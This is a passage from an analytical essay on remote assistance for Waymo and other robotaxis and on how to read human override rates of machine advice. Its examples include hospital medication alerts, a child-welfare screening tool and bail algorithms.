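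Some of the 70 agents also belong to an event response team, which deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer than 70 are available to respond to vehicles' requests for guidance. The ratio is also out of date. Jalopnik later put the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that two recall filings covered 4,488. If 70 agents were still on duty, 4,488 vehicles would mean about 64 per agent, but Waymo may well have hired more agents.

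In March 2026 Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's Board of Supervisors the ratio of its remote operators to its fleet, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 operators gives about 43 vehicles per operator, but outsiders cannot work out how many vehicles are moving at a given time, such as 6 p.m. on a Saturday, or how many agents are qualified to respond to them.

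### Seven companies and no request rate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven American developers of automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. He asked how often their remote assistance sessions took place, for example per mile or per trip, and what share of these sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. All seven refused to disclose the frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

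Aurora, Tesla and Motional all declined to say how often people guide their vehicles remotely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies" for the company's driverless trucks. Tesla skipped the question but answered the ones before and after it. Motional gave no rate, but reported that the share of its remote interactions that helped a vehicle past an unusual stationary obstacle fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% by 2026.

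Motional offered this as a sign of progress, and it probably is one, but the percentages alone don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 interactions in some period of 2022 concerned obstacles. If the number of other interactions stayed at 100 and obstacles fell to 6% of the total, about 106 interactions would remain, a fall of nearly 90%. If the total instead stayed at 1,000, obstacles would account for 60 interactions, and other problems would have risen from 100 to 940.

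Waymo made the most substantial argument for withholding the rate. Its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote in the company's letter that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS" (automated driving system). He explained that a vehicle may send a request even when it can confidently proceed, and that the vehicle resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an agent answers.

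This is partly right about competence. If nine out of ten requests lapse unanswered, counting them all overstates the vehicles' need for help tenfold. But in the same answer McNamara wrote that improvements to the driving system had materially reduced the number of requests per mile. If a lower rate is evidence of better driving, the rate must at least partly reflect performance.

The argument fails as a point about staffing, because an agent may open a request and study the scene for several seconds before the vehicle solves the problem and drives on. Such a request takes up the agent's time even though the agent never answers it. McNamara himself wrote that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to make sure that it has enough staff, which implies that the number of requests matters.

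Not every vehicle can drive on without an answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that a vehicle requesting confirmation at a traffic light without power waits until an agent deals with the request. The "vast majority" is therefore an average over very different kinds of request. Agents also check whether a cabin is clean and suggest paths around obstacles, and a late answer may matter little for some requests but block a junction for others.

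May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, objected that its rate keeps changing as its technology improves, and that companies have no standard way to measure it, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. The objection to comparing companies is sound, since two companies could choose definitions as different as those in the invented robotaxi log. It is a weaker reason for publishing nothing, because a company that kept one definition and stated it could still show its own trend from year to year.

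California has also shown that a regulator can impose a common measure. Its utilities commission requires every company to report "stoppage events", which it defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The definition has flaws, and Waymo has complained that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain whether the vehicle needed the help it got.

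A cautious company sets its vehicles to ask for help at a lower level of uncertainty than a reckless one does, so it would look worse if judged only by how often they ask. Markey's office therefore went too far in arguing that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The rate would be informative if reported with the types of request and the waiting times, but Markey did not get any of this information. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, he has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is preparing legislation.

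### Latency and the longer wait

The companies were more willing to discuss latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the assistant. Waymo gave median one-way latencies of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its agents in the Philippines, who make up half of its remote workforce. May Mobility gave 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500, and Nuro gave 200. Zoox's worst case was 333. At Motional, a signal took 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

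Markey's office found the spread alarming and cited research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour a car travels four metres in that time, so a remote driver would brake for a pedestrian four metres late. A vehicle that only takes advice from remote staff brakes by itself. Markey's office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for this kind of remote assistance. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may sometimes drive a vehicle remotely, and then at no more than 10 miles an hour.

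Signal travel accounts for little of the delay in assistance. An answer that takes 30 seconds lasts 120 times as long as Waymo's slower signal, so moving an agent from Manila to Michigan would shorten the exchange by well under 1%. Markey had asked for something more useful, the average and worst-case time between a vehicle's request and a person starting to deal with it. McNamara replied that the average time from request to answer was "a matter of seconds" but gave no worst case, although a very bad delay had already occurred in San Francisco.

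### What happens when every vehicle asks at once

Ten agents who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 20 requests a minute. If 10 a minute arrive on an ordinary day, the agents are busy half the time and almost no request has to wait. If a citywide event raises arrivals to 40 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 requests every minute.

The backlog grows by 20 requests every minute. After 10 minutes, 200 vehicles are waiting, and the last to join the queue will wait 10 minutes. Of the 400 requests sent so far, 320 will wait over two minutes for an agent. Each of those would count as a stoppage in California if the vehicle could not move in the meantime. If requests then fall back to 10 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by only 10 a minute and need another 20 minutes to clear it, so the 10-minute surge causes delays for 30 minutes in total.

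On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local power company, cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but a vehicle may first ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo's filing to the utilities commission gives the course of the day:

- Some lights were out by noon. Waymo reported no notable trouble in the first hours.
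- At about 3 pm it began to call vehicles back because its own depots had lost power.
- At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume, and answers slowed down. Some vehicles stood at dark junctions while they waited.
- At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service.

Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's director of emergency management, gave a different account of the early hours. She told a hearing in March that problems with the fleet began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

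Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two each. SFCTA later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this confuses stops with vehicles. Waymo cautioned that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, not to vehicles waiting for an agent. The count also excludes waits of less than two minutes.

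Over 96% of these stops ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, but a vehicle that blocked a junction for 20 minutes before driving on would count towards that figure. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its vehicles had obstructed traffic. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three vehicles got in the way of emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The city's staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline also needed people to answer it, and the blackout had caused a surge of calls.

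Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the jump in requests is poor evidence that they couldn't manage such junctions. The jump does show that a ratio like 43 vehicles per agent works only if the vehicles' difficulties are unrelated and so come at different times, whereas a blackout gives hundreds of vehicles the same difficulty in the same hour.

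The rule for when vehicles should request confirmation made matters worse. In the transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard said that the company had designed the protocol with "a bias towards" requesting confirmation during the early stages of its deployment. With a small fleet and spare agents, a request causes almost no delay. By December the fleet had grown, and at five o'clock each new request delayed every vehicle behind it in the queue. A system that accounted for this delay would have raised its threshold for asking as the queue grew.

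Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The timing supports him, since Waymo did not suspend the service until almost an hour after requests surged. In the example above, 55 minutes of the surge would leave 1,100 vehicles in the queue. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted to let passengers finish their trips. But the rule for when a car asks for help is part of its software, so operational and software failures are harder to separate than Koopman's phrase suggests.

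The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has worked on the SAE levels, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer in order of arrival, they may clear a vehicle that still cannot move because the one in front is waiting its turn. Smith suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can lengthen delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He had seen such systems elsewhere in the industry but made clear that he was speculating about Waymo. He also considered vehicles that just pause in a live traffic lane when they need help, where a human driver would not. He would arguably call such a vehicle Level 3, because it has not reached a minimal risk condition by itself.

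A company can prepare for the next surge by keeping more staff ready, reducing how often its vehicles request help, or taking vehicles off the road. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, co-author of the waiting-time formula, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In the example above, that would mean ten more agents who would be idle on most days.

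Waymo now gets an internal alert when vehicles' requests for help with dark traffic signals suddenly rise, and it can mark a region as blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain explains that vehicles in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark light. This should prevent a queue of requests. It also removes a human check from thousands of crossings, so if the next blackout produces few requests, the low count will reflect the new instruction. Judging whether the vehicles cross dark junctions safely will require other records, such as those of crashes and near misses.

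Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo has since paused its whole San Francisco service, from 4 am on 23 November 2026, ahead of a series of storms. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that its vehicles had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before. Waymo vehicles were also involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, after which the city's mayor asked for statewide standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

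### When the guidance is wrong

The calculations so far assume, as KnowNo's guarantee does, that the human's answer is right. But a remote agent in Austin, Texas, gave a wrong answer on the morning of 12 January 2026.

In preliminary findings, the US National Transportation Safety Board describes a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Texas law requires traffic to stop for such a bus. A Waymo car with nobody on board approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

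Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The vehicle had stopped correctly and asked the right question. Without an answer, it might have stayed where it was or gone anyway, so it is unclear whether the agent made the outcome worse. But the request did not improve the outcome. Designers who treat *q*, the chance of an error with help, as zero will make their vehicles rely too heavily on the answers.

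Markey's office contrasted this case with an earlier assurance from all seven companies that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Zoox wrote that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". The Austin case shows that these statements cover little, though it does not prove them false.

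The examples in the companies' letters concern obstacles. Waymo described a vehicle that held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Motional's vehicles will not proceed if they detect an object in the way. A vehicle can detect such obstacles with its own sensors, whatever the agent believes. The question in Austin was about a fact that the vehicle had failed to settle with those sensors, so it had little independent means of catching a wrong answer. The lane ahead was clear, so checking for obstacles would not have revealed the error.

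A designer could still have the vehicle combine an agent's answer with its own estimate, using Bayes' rule. As an invented example, if the vehicle estimates a 60% chance that the bus's signals are active, and agents get such questions wrong 1% of the time, a "No" lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If the vehicle's initial estimate is 95%, a "No" lowers it only to 16%, which is far too high to drive past children. The vehicle could then wait or ask a second agent, which would add to the pool's work. The NTSB has not published the vehicle's actual estimate. The calculation also assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the vehicle's uncertainty, which is unlikely if glare or a bad camera angle affects both.

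Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The agent worked in Michigan, so the longer signal path to the Philippines was not a factor. An ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds is also unlikely to explain the error, because the bus was stopped long enough for four other cars to pass. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Remote guidance is at most part of the problem, since the Austin school district had reported several other Waymo vehicles passing stopped buses, and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025.

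Even careful agents would make such mistakes regularly in a fleet of this size. If Waymo's 70 agents were busy half the time at 30 seconds per answer, they would give about 100,000 answers a day. An error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about ten wrong answers a day. Waymo judges its agents by both correctness and handling time. The two can conflict, because an agent who takes another five seconds to look for a stop arm makes other vehicles wait.

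## What declined recommendations show

The remote agent in Austin answered the vehicle's query incorrectly, and a person who overrides a machine can be wrong too. Hospitals have counted overrides for longer than most organizations. Their prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor's order could cause a drug interaction or an allergic reaction, or exceeds a safe dose. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts, and in some hospitals they dismiss nine out of ten. That rate is consistent with the alerts being useless, as a critic of the software might argue, and with doctors being careless, as a patient-safety officer might argue.

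### Two hospitals with the same override rate

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the person can follow or decline it, so there are four possible outcomes. The same four outcomes are possible when a developer approves or refuses a coding agent's commands.

| | The person follows | The person declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is right** | Correct reliance | Mistaken override, or under-reliance |
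| **The machine is wrong** | Over-reliance | Justified override |

An override rate is based on the total of the right-hand column, so it doesn't distinguish between the column's two cells. Two invented hospitals, Northside and Southside, each have software that shows 1,000 alerts in a month. An alert is warranted if the doctor should change the order because of it.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
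| Warranted alerts | 100 | 500 |
| Doctors follow | 70 | 50 |
| Doctors override | 30 | 450 |
| Unwarranted alerts | 900 | 500 |
| Doctors follow | 30 | 50 |
| Doctors override | 870 | 450 |
| **Override rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Justified share of overrides** | **97%** | **50%** |

Northside has poor software and good doctors. Nine in ten of its alerts are unwarranted, but the doctors still pick out 70 of the 100 that are warranted. Southside's software is right half the time, but its doctors follow one in ten of both the warranted and the unwarranted alerts, which is no better than choosing at random.

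The algebra resembles that of the takeover count. Let *w* be the share of alerts that are warranted, *H* the share of warranted alerts that doctors follow, and *F* the share of unwarranted alerts that they follow. Then:

override rate = 1 − [*w* × *H* + (1 − *w*) × *F*]

The override rate alone cannot determine three unknown quantities. If Northside's doctors moved to Southside and kept their habits, they would follow 350 warranted alerts and about 17 unwarranted ones, and the override rate would drop from 90% to 63%. A manager might credit the doctors for the drop, although only the software would have changed.

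Neither column includes the dangerous orders for which the software showed no alert. To learn about those, a hospital has to look at its patients.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, separates two things that an override rate mixes together. **Sensitivity** is how well a person can tell warranted alerts from unwarranted ones. The **decision criterion** is how much evidence the person wants before following one. (In medicine "sensitivity" usually means the share of real cases that a test detects. Here it describes the doctor's discernment.)

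In the simplest version of the theory, every alert leaves the doctor with an impression of some strength. Warranted alerts leave stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The doctor follows an alert whenever the impression passes a threshold. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

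A positive criterion means reluctance to follow recommendations. Northside's doctors have a sensitivity of about 2.4 and a criterion of 0.65, while Southside's have a sensitivity of zero and a criterion of 1.28.

The distinction matters when a hospital tries to fix the problem. Suppose Southside's management urges its doctors to take alerts more seriously, and they begin to follow half of them instead of a tenth. The override rate falls from 90% to 50%. But doctors who cannot tell warranted alerts from unwarranted ones will follow 250 of each, so they will still be right in 500 of 1,000 cases. Patients would benefit overall only if ignoring a warranted alert does more harm than changing a drug needlessly. To raise sensitivity, Southside would have to give its doctors better information or more time.

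### Appropriate reliance

Researchers who study advice from AI systems use the term **appropriate reliance** for following advice when it is right and declining it when it is wrong. They can't measure it just by checking whether the person's final answer matches the AI's, because a doctor who agrees with a correct diagnosis may have reached it alone.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. They then set aside every case in which the first decision already matched the advice, because such a case can't reveal who relied on whom. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts the same rule. Two ratios remain:

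relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

A perfect score is 1 on both. Medication alerts happen to come close to this design, because the order the doctor has just entered serves as the first decision.

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. The software that advised them was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right about eight and wrong about eight. Half the participants saw only the software's verdict, while the others also saw which words had influenced it.

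Without the highlighted words, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (their relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (a relative self-reliance of 71.9%). They mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so it is doubtful that the 71.9% shows people could often recognise wrong advice, as Schemmer and colleagues concluded. Participants who saw the highlighted words switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time, so they did show some discernment, though the rise in correct switches was only just significant.

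Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate when the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. After seeing the advice, the group with explanations improved from 53.9% accuracy to 56.3%, while the group without them fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. The advice was right half the time, so on these averages only the group with explanations meets the definition.

A later experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), had less encouraging results for explanations. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations seem to have lowered people's criterion for accepting advice, with little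 change in their sensitivity to whether it was correct.

Most of this evidence comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, 20 of which used novices. The studies were also based on three different conceptions of appropriate reliance, so their scores are hard to compare.

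### Following too much, or following the wrong ones

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of reliance. Teams of people and machines often do worse than the machine alone, which suggests that people override it too much, but most of the losses in the same experiments come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. The definition also treats a wrong choice between nearly equal options the same as a serious mistake.

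One framework defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the machine's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. It then compares three scores: the person's, that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and that of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the machine exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the two ideal scores is the **reliance loss**, which comes from following the machine too often or too rarely. The difference between the second ideal score and the person's score is the **discrimination loss**, which comes from following the machine in the wrong cases.

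If doctors earn one point for every right decision, and the patients' charts contain enough information to decide every alert correctly, an ideal doctor would score 1,000 at either hospital. Northside's doctors score 940. They follow 100 alerts, which is the ideal number, so they have no reliance loss, and all 60 missing points are discrimination loss. Southside's doctors score 500. An ideal doctor who could follow only 100 alerts there would score 600, so 400 of the missing points are reliance loss and 100 are discrimination loss.

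A hospital with a large reliance loss can't necessarily recover it by changing how often its doctors follow the software. If Southside's doctors followed half of all alerts at random, their reliance loss would fall to zero, but their discrimination loss would rise to 500 and their score would stay the same.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to published experiments. In one, people answered questions from an American law-school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the system too much. People did rely on it too much, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, again with hotel reviews, the software was much better than the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker gained almost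 nothing by consulting them, so the best override rate in such a case is close to zero.

### Medication alerts

Override rates in hospitals have been high since they were first measured. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* cites early studies in which doctors overrode 58%, 88% and 95% of alerts, and recent ones in which they overrode 91%, 94% and 96%. In the hospital it examined, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. Most such figures come from computer logs. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) instead watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

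Researchers estimate how many overrides were justified by having pharmacists, doctors or nurses review the patients' charts for a sample of them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 such studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Each study had its own criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier research and clinical experience. For example, when a doctor dismissed a dose warning with the reason "will monitor as recommended", reviewers would accept the override if the guidelines supported monitoring.

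The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies, and the override rate did not predict it. Poly and colleagues list results by alert type from Karen Nanji and her colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011. Doctors in that study overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides.

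The table lists these alongside results from two intensive care studies in the same review. The last column assumes that the overrides in each sample were typical.

| Study and type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, 2009–2011: allergy | 77.4% | 92.0% | 62 |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011: kidney function | 78.0% | 12.0% | 686 |
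| Intensive care, September 2016 to April 2017: dose | 93.0% | 88.8% | 104 |
| Intensive care, July 2016 to April 2017: dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 543 |
| Intensive care, July 2016 to April 2017: kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 121 |

Doctors in intensive care overrode nearly every kidney alert, while outpatient doctors overrode less than four-fifths of theirs. A hospital that used override rates to decide who needed retraining would choose the intensive-care doctors, even though the outpatient doctors made more than five times as many inappropriate overrides per alert.

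These judgements have their own weaknesses. In most of the studies that measured agreement, two reviewers of the same override nearly always agreed, with scores of 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This shows that they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be bad. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug-interaction alerts in primary care in the same years as Nanji's outpatient study. In Poly and colleagues' table, doctors overrode 60% of these alerts in both studies. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 12% in Nanji's. Different samples or stricter criteria seem likelier to explain the gap than such a large difference between the doctors.

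The choice of sample can also bias the result. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. But the researchers had picked the 382 from 20 medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, because they expected those alerts to be less relevant. The 7.3% therefore cannot be generalized to all 39,286 alerts the hospital's software had produced.

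There is less evidence linking overrides to patient harm than the volume of research would suggest. Only 5 of the 23 studies in the review looked at harmful drug effects. Poly and colleagues mark all five as showing the expected increase due to inappropriate overrides, but they don't say how large it was. Without that figure, a hospital can't tell whether a campaign against overrides would prevent many injuries or hardly any.

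### Alert fatigue

Doctors who see many pointless alerts come to dismiss the important ones too, which hospital staff call **alert fatigue**. The term covers two processes, and both raise the override rate.

In one, the doctor adjusts to the odds. Suppose that ignoring a warranted alert does 10 times as much harm as changing an order needlessly, which causes delay and leaves the patient with a second-best drug. Following an alert is then worthwhile when the chance that it is warranted exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. The doctor needs strong reasons to dismiss an alert if half of all alerts are warranted, but strong reasons to follow one if only 1 in 100 is. Raising the criterion for following alerts in this way is sensible, and the doctor could still look at each one with care.

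In the other case, the doctor dismisses alerts before reading the name of the drug, and sensitivity falls towards zero, as it has at Southside. (Long spells with nothing to correct can also reduce attention, though through a different mechanism.) To tell the two cases apart, a hospital has to compare how doctors treat warranted and unwarranted alerts.

Doctors' reasons for overriding alerts can help hospitals decide which alerts to cut. Two of the most common are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Software with access to the patient's history could check for past tolerance and, if it finds it, not show the alert. Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals start with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and hospital drug lists, because reviewers approved a large share of those overrides.

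A hospital that removes unwarranted alerts should not expect its override rate to fall much. If Northside removed half of its unwarranted alerts and its doctors kept their habits, 550 alerts would remain and the doctors would override 465 of them, so the rate would fall from 90% to 85%. Someone who watched only the rate would think the project had failed, even though it had removed nearly half of each doctor's interruptions.

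### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Chart reviewers can judge whether an override was defensible, but to learn whether overrides improve outcomes, researchers need cases where a machine is wrong and people don't know it. A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided such a case.

Workers at the hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts, from public records, how likely each child is to be removed from home or to be the subject of another report. It converts the highest prediction in the family into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the tool flags the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it. The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records, often as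 zeros, so some families had received the wrong score.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes the tool's introduction. They left out reports that the law requires the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation, because workers had no choice in those cases.

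The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they selected them differently. Among reports whose correct score would have triggered the flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Workers also resisted some of the tool's errors. They declined to investigate 34% of all the cases it flagged and 43% of those it flagged by mistake, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. The overall figure includes the mistaken flags, so the gap in refusal rates between correct and mistaken flags must be somewhat wider than nine points. But workers still investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake.

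The contrast was sharper where the tool's score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families and 15% of the others. The workers had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect.

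De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons. The workers heard the call and could look up the records in a separate system, where the values were correct. They had also done the job for years without a score. Workers who joined after the tool arrived might not do as well, and nobody has tested that here.

An "error" in this study is a difference between the score the tool displayed and the score it should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction. Workers investigated the cases that deserved a flag about equally often whatever score they saw, which is puzzling because the investigation rate for such cases had jumped in the month the tool arrived. Perhaps the calls about families with the most badly mistaken scores also sounded the most alarming.

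### Judges who override a bail algorithm

Overrides have a much worse record when the machine works as intended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but the judges were free to disagree. By law, they could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial ("misconduct" in the study).

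The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Their overrides made the misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

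The good and the poor judges overrode recommendations at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court administrator therefore could not use override rates to tell which judges to trust.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said that they gave weight to mental health, drug problems and money. The weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after a defendant in another, unrelated case of theirs was arrested for a serious violent crime. Together with the Allegheny findings, this suggests that a useful override requires a person who has relevant information that the machine lacks or has got wrong, and who can separate it from noise. The hotline workers met both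 conditions, while most of the judges had the information but could not use it well.

### The defendants nobody could observe

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the bail study had no record of what detained defendants would have done if released. It had to overcome this lack of data, a problem that affects almost any attempt to score overrides.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would also have released 80. They agree on 70 of the releases. Misconduct is committed by 10 of those 70 people and by 4 of the 10 whom only the judge would release, so the judge's misconduct rate is 14 out of 80, or 17.5%. The algorithm's rate depends on the 10 people it would have released but the judge detained. The court's records don't show how many of them would have committed misconduct. If 1 would have, the algorithm's rate is 13.8% and the overrides did harm.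 If 8 would have, it is 22.5% and the overrides protected the public.

When Angelova and colleagues made only the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They narrowed this down with the way the court assigns cases:

1. Defendants arrested at the same time and place come before whichever judge is on shift, which is close to a random draw. On average, therefore, each judge sees the same mix of people.
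2. Some judges release nearly everyone whose risk score is below a given level. Their defendants show how the whole group behaves, including the kind of person whom a stricter judge would have detained.
3. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot misconduct against release rates across judges and extend the line to 100%.
4. The result is the misconduct rate that the algorithm would produce if it released everyone below that score. The researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the score where both release the same share of defendants.

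The last step also uses outcomes to separate leniency from skill, which is the earlier distinction between criterion and sensitivity. A judge who overrides only because she wants to release more people will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would have at her release rate. She can do better or worse than the algorithm only if she ranks defendants differently.

The method assumes that the extended line is accurate and that judges care only about what the law allows. The results held under several definitions of misconduct and within groups of defendants defined by race, age and type of charge. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so the study supports a claim about judges as a group and would be a poor basis for disciplining any one of them.

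Simpler comparisons can easily mislead. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than low-risk defendants whom judges released in line with it. This gap doesn't show that the lenient overrides were mistakes, because any working risk score would produce one even if every one of those overrides was wise.

Allegheny has the same gap in its records. Investigators could open a case only for families they visited, so nobody knows how many of the families workers screened out needed help.

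### Following advice for cover

Pressures that have little to do with accuracy also affect override rates. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior soon after. Misconduct rates changed little. The algorithm was no better before elections, but judges would have had more to explain if they had released someone against its advice.

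In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found something similar with lenient advice. She compared bail cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with those in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. If so, any low override rate partly reflects how much blame people expect for disagreeing with a machine.

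### Advisories that pilots must follow

In aviation, the designers of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) want no overrides, or almost none. TCAS detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. The systems in two converging aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

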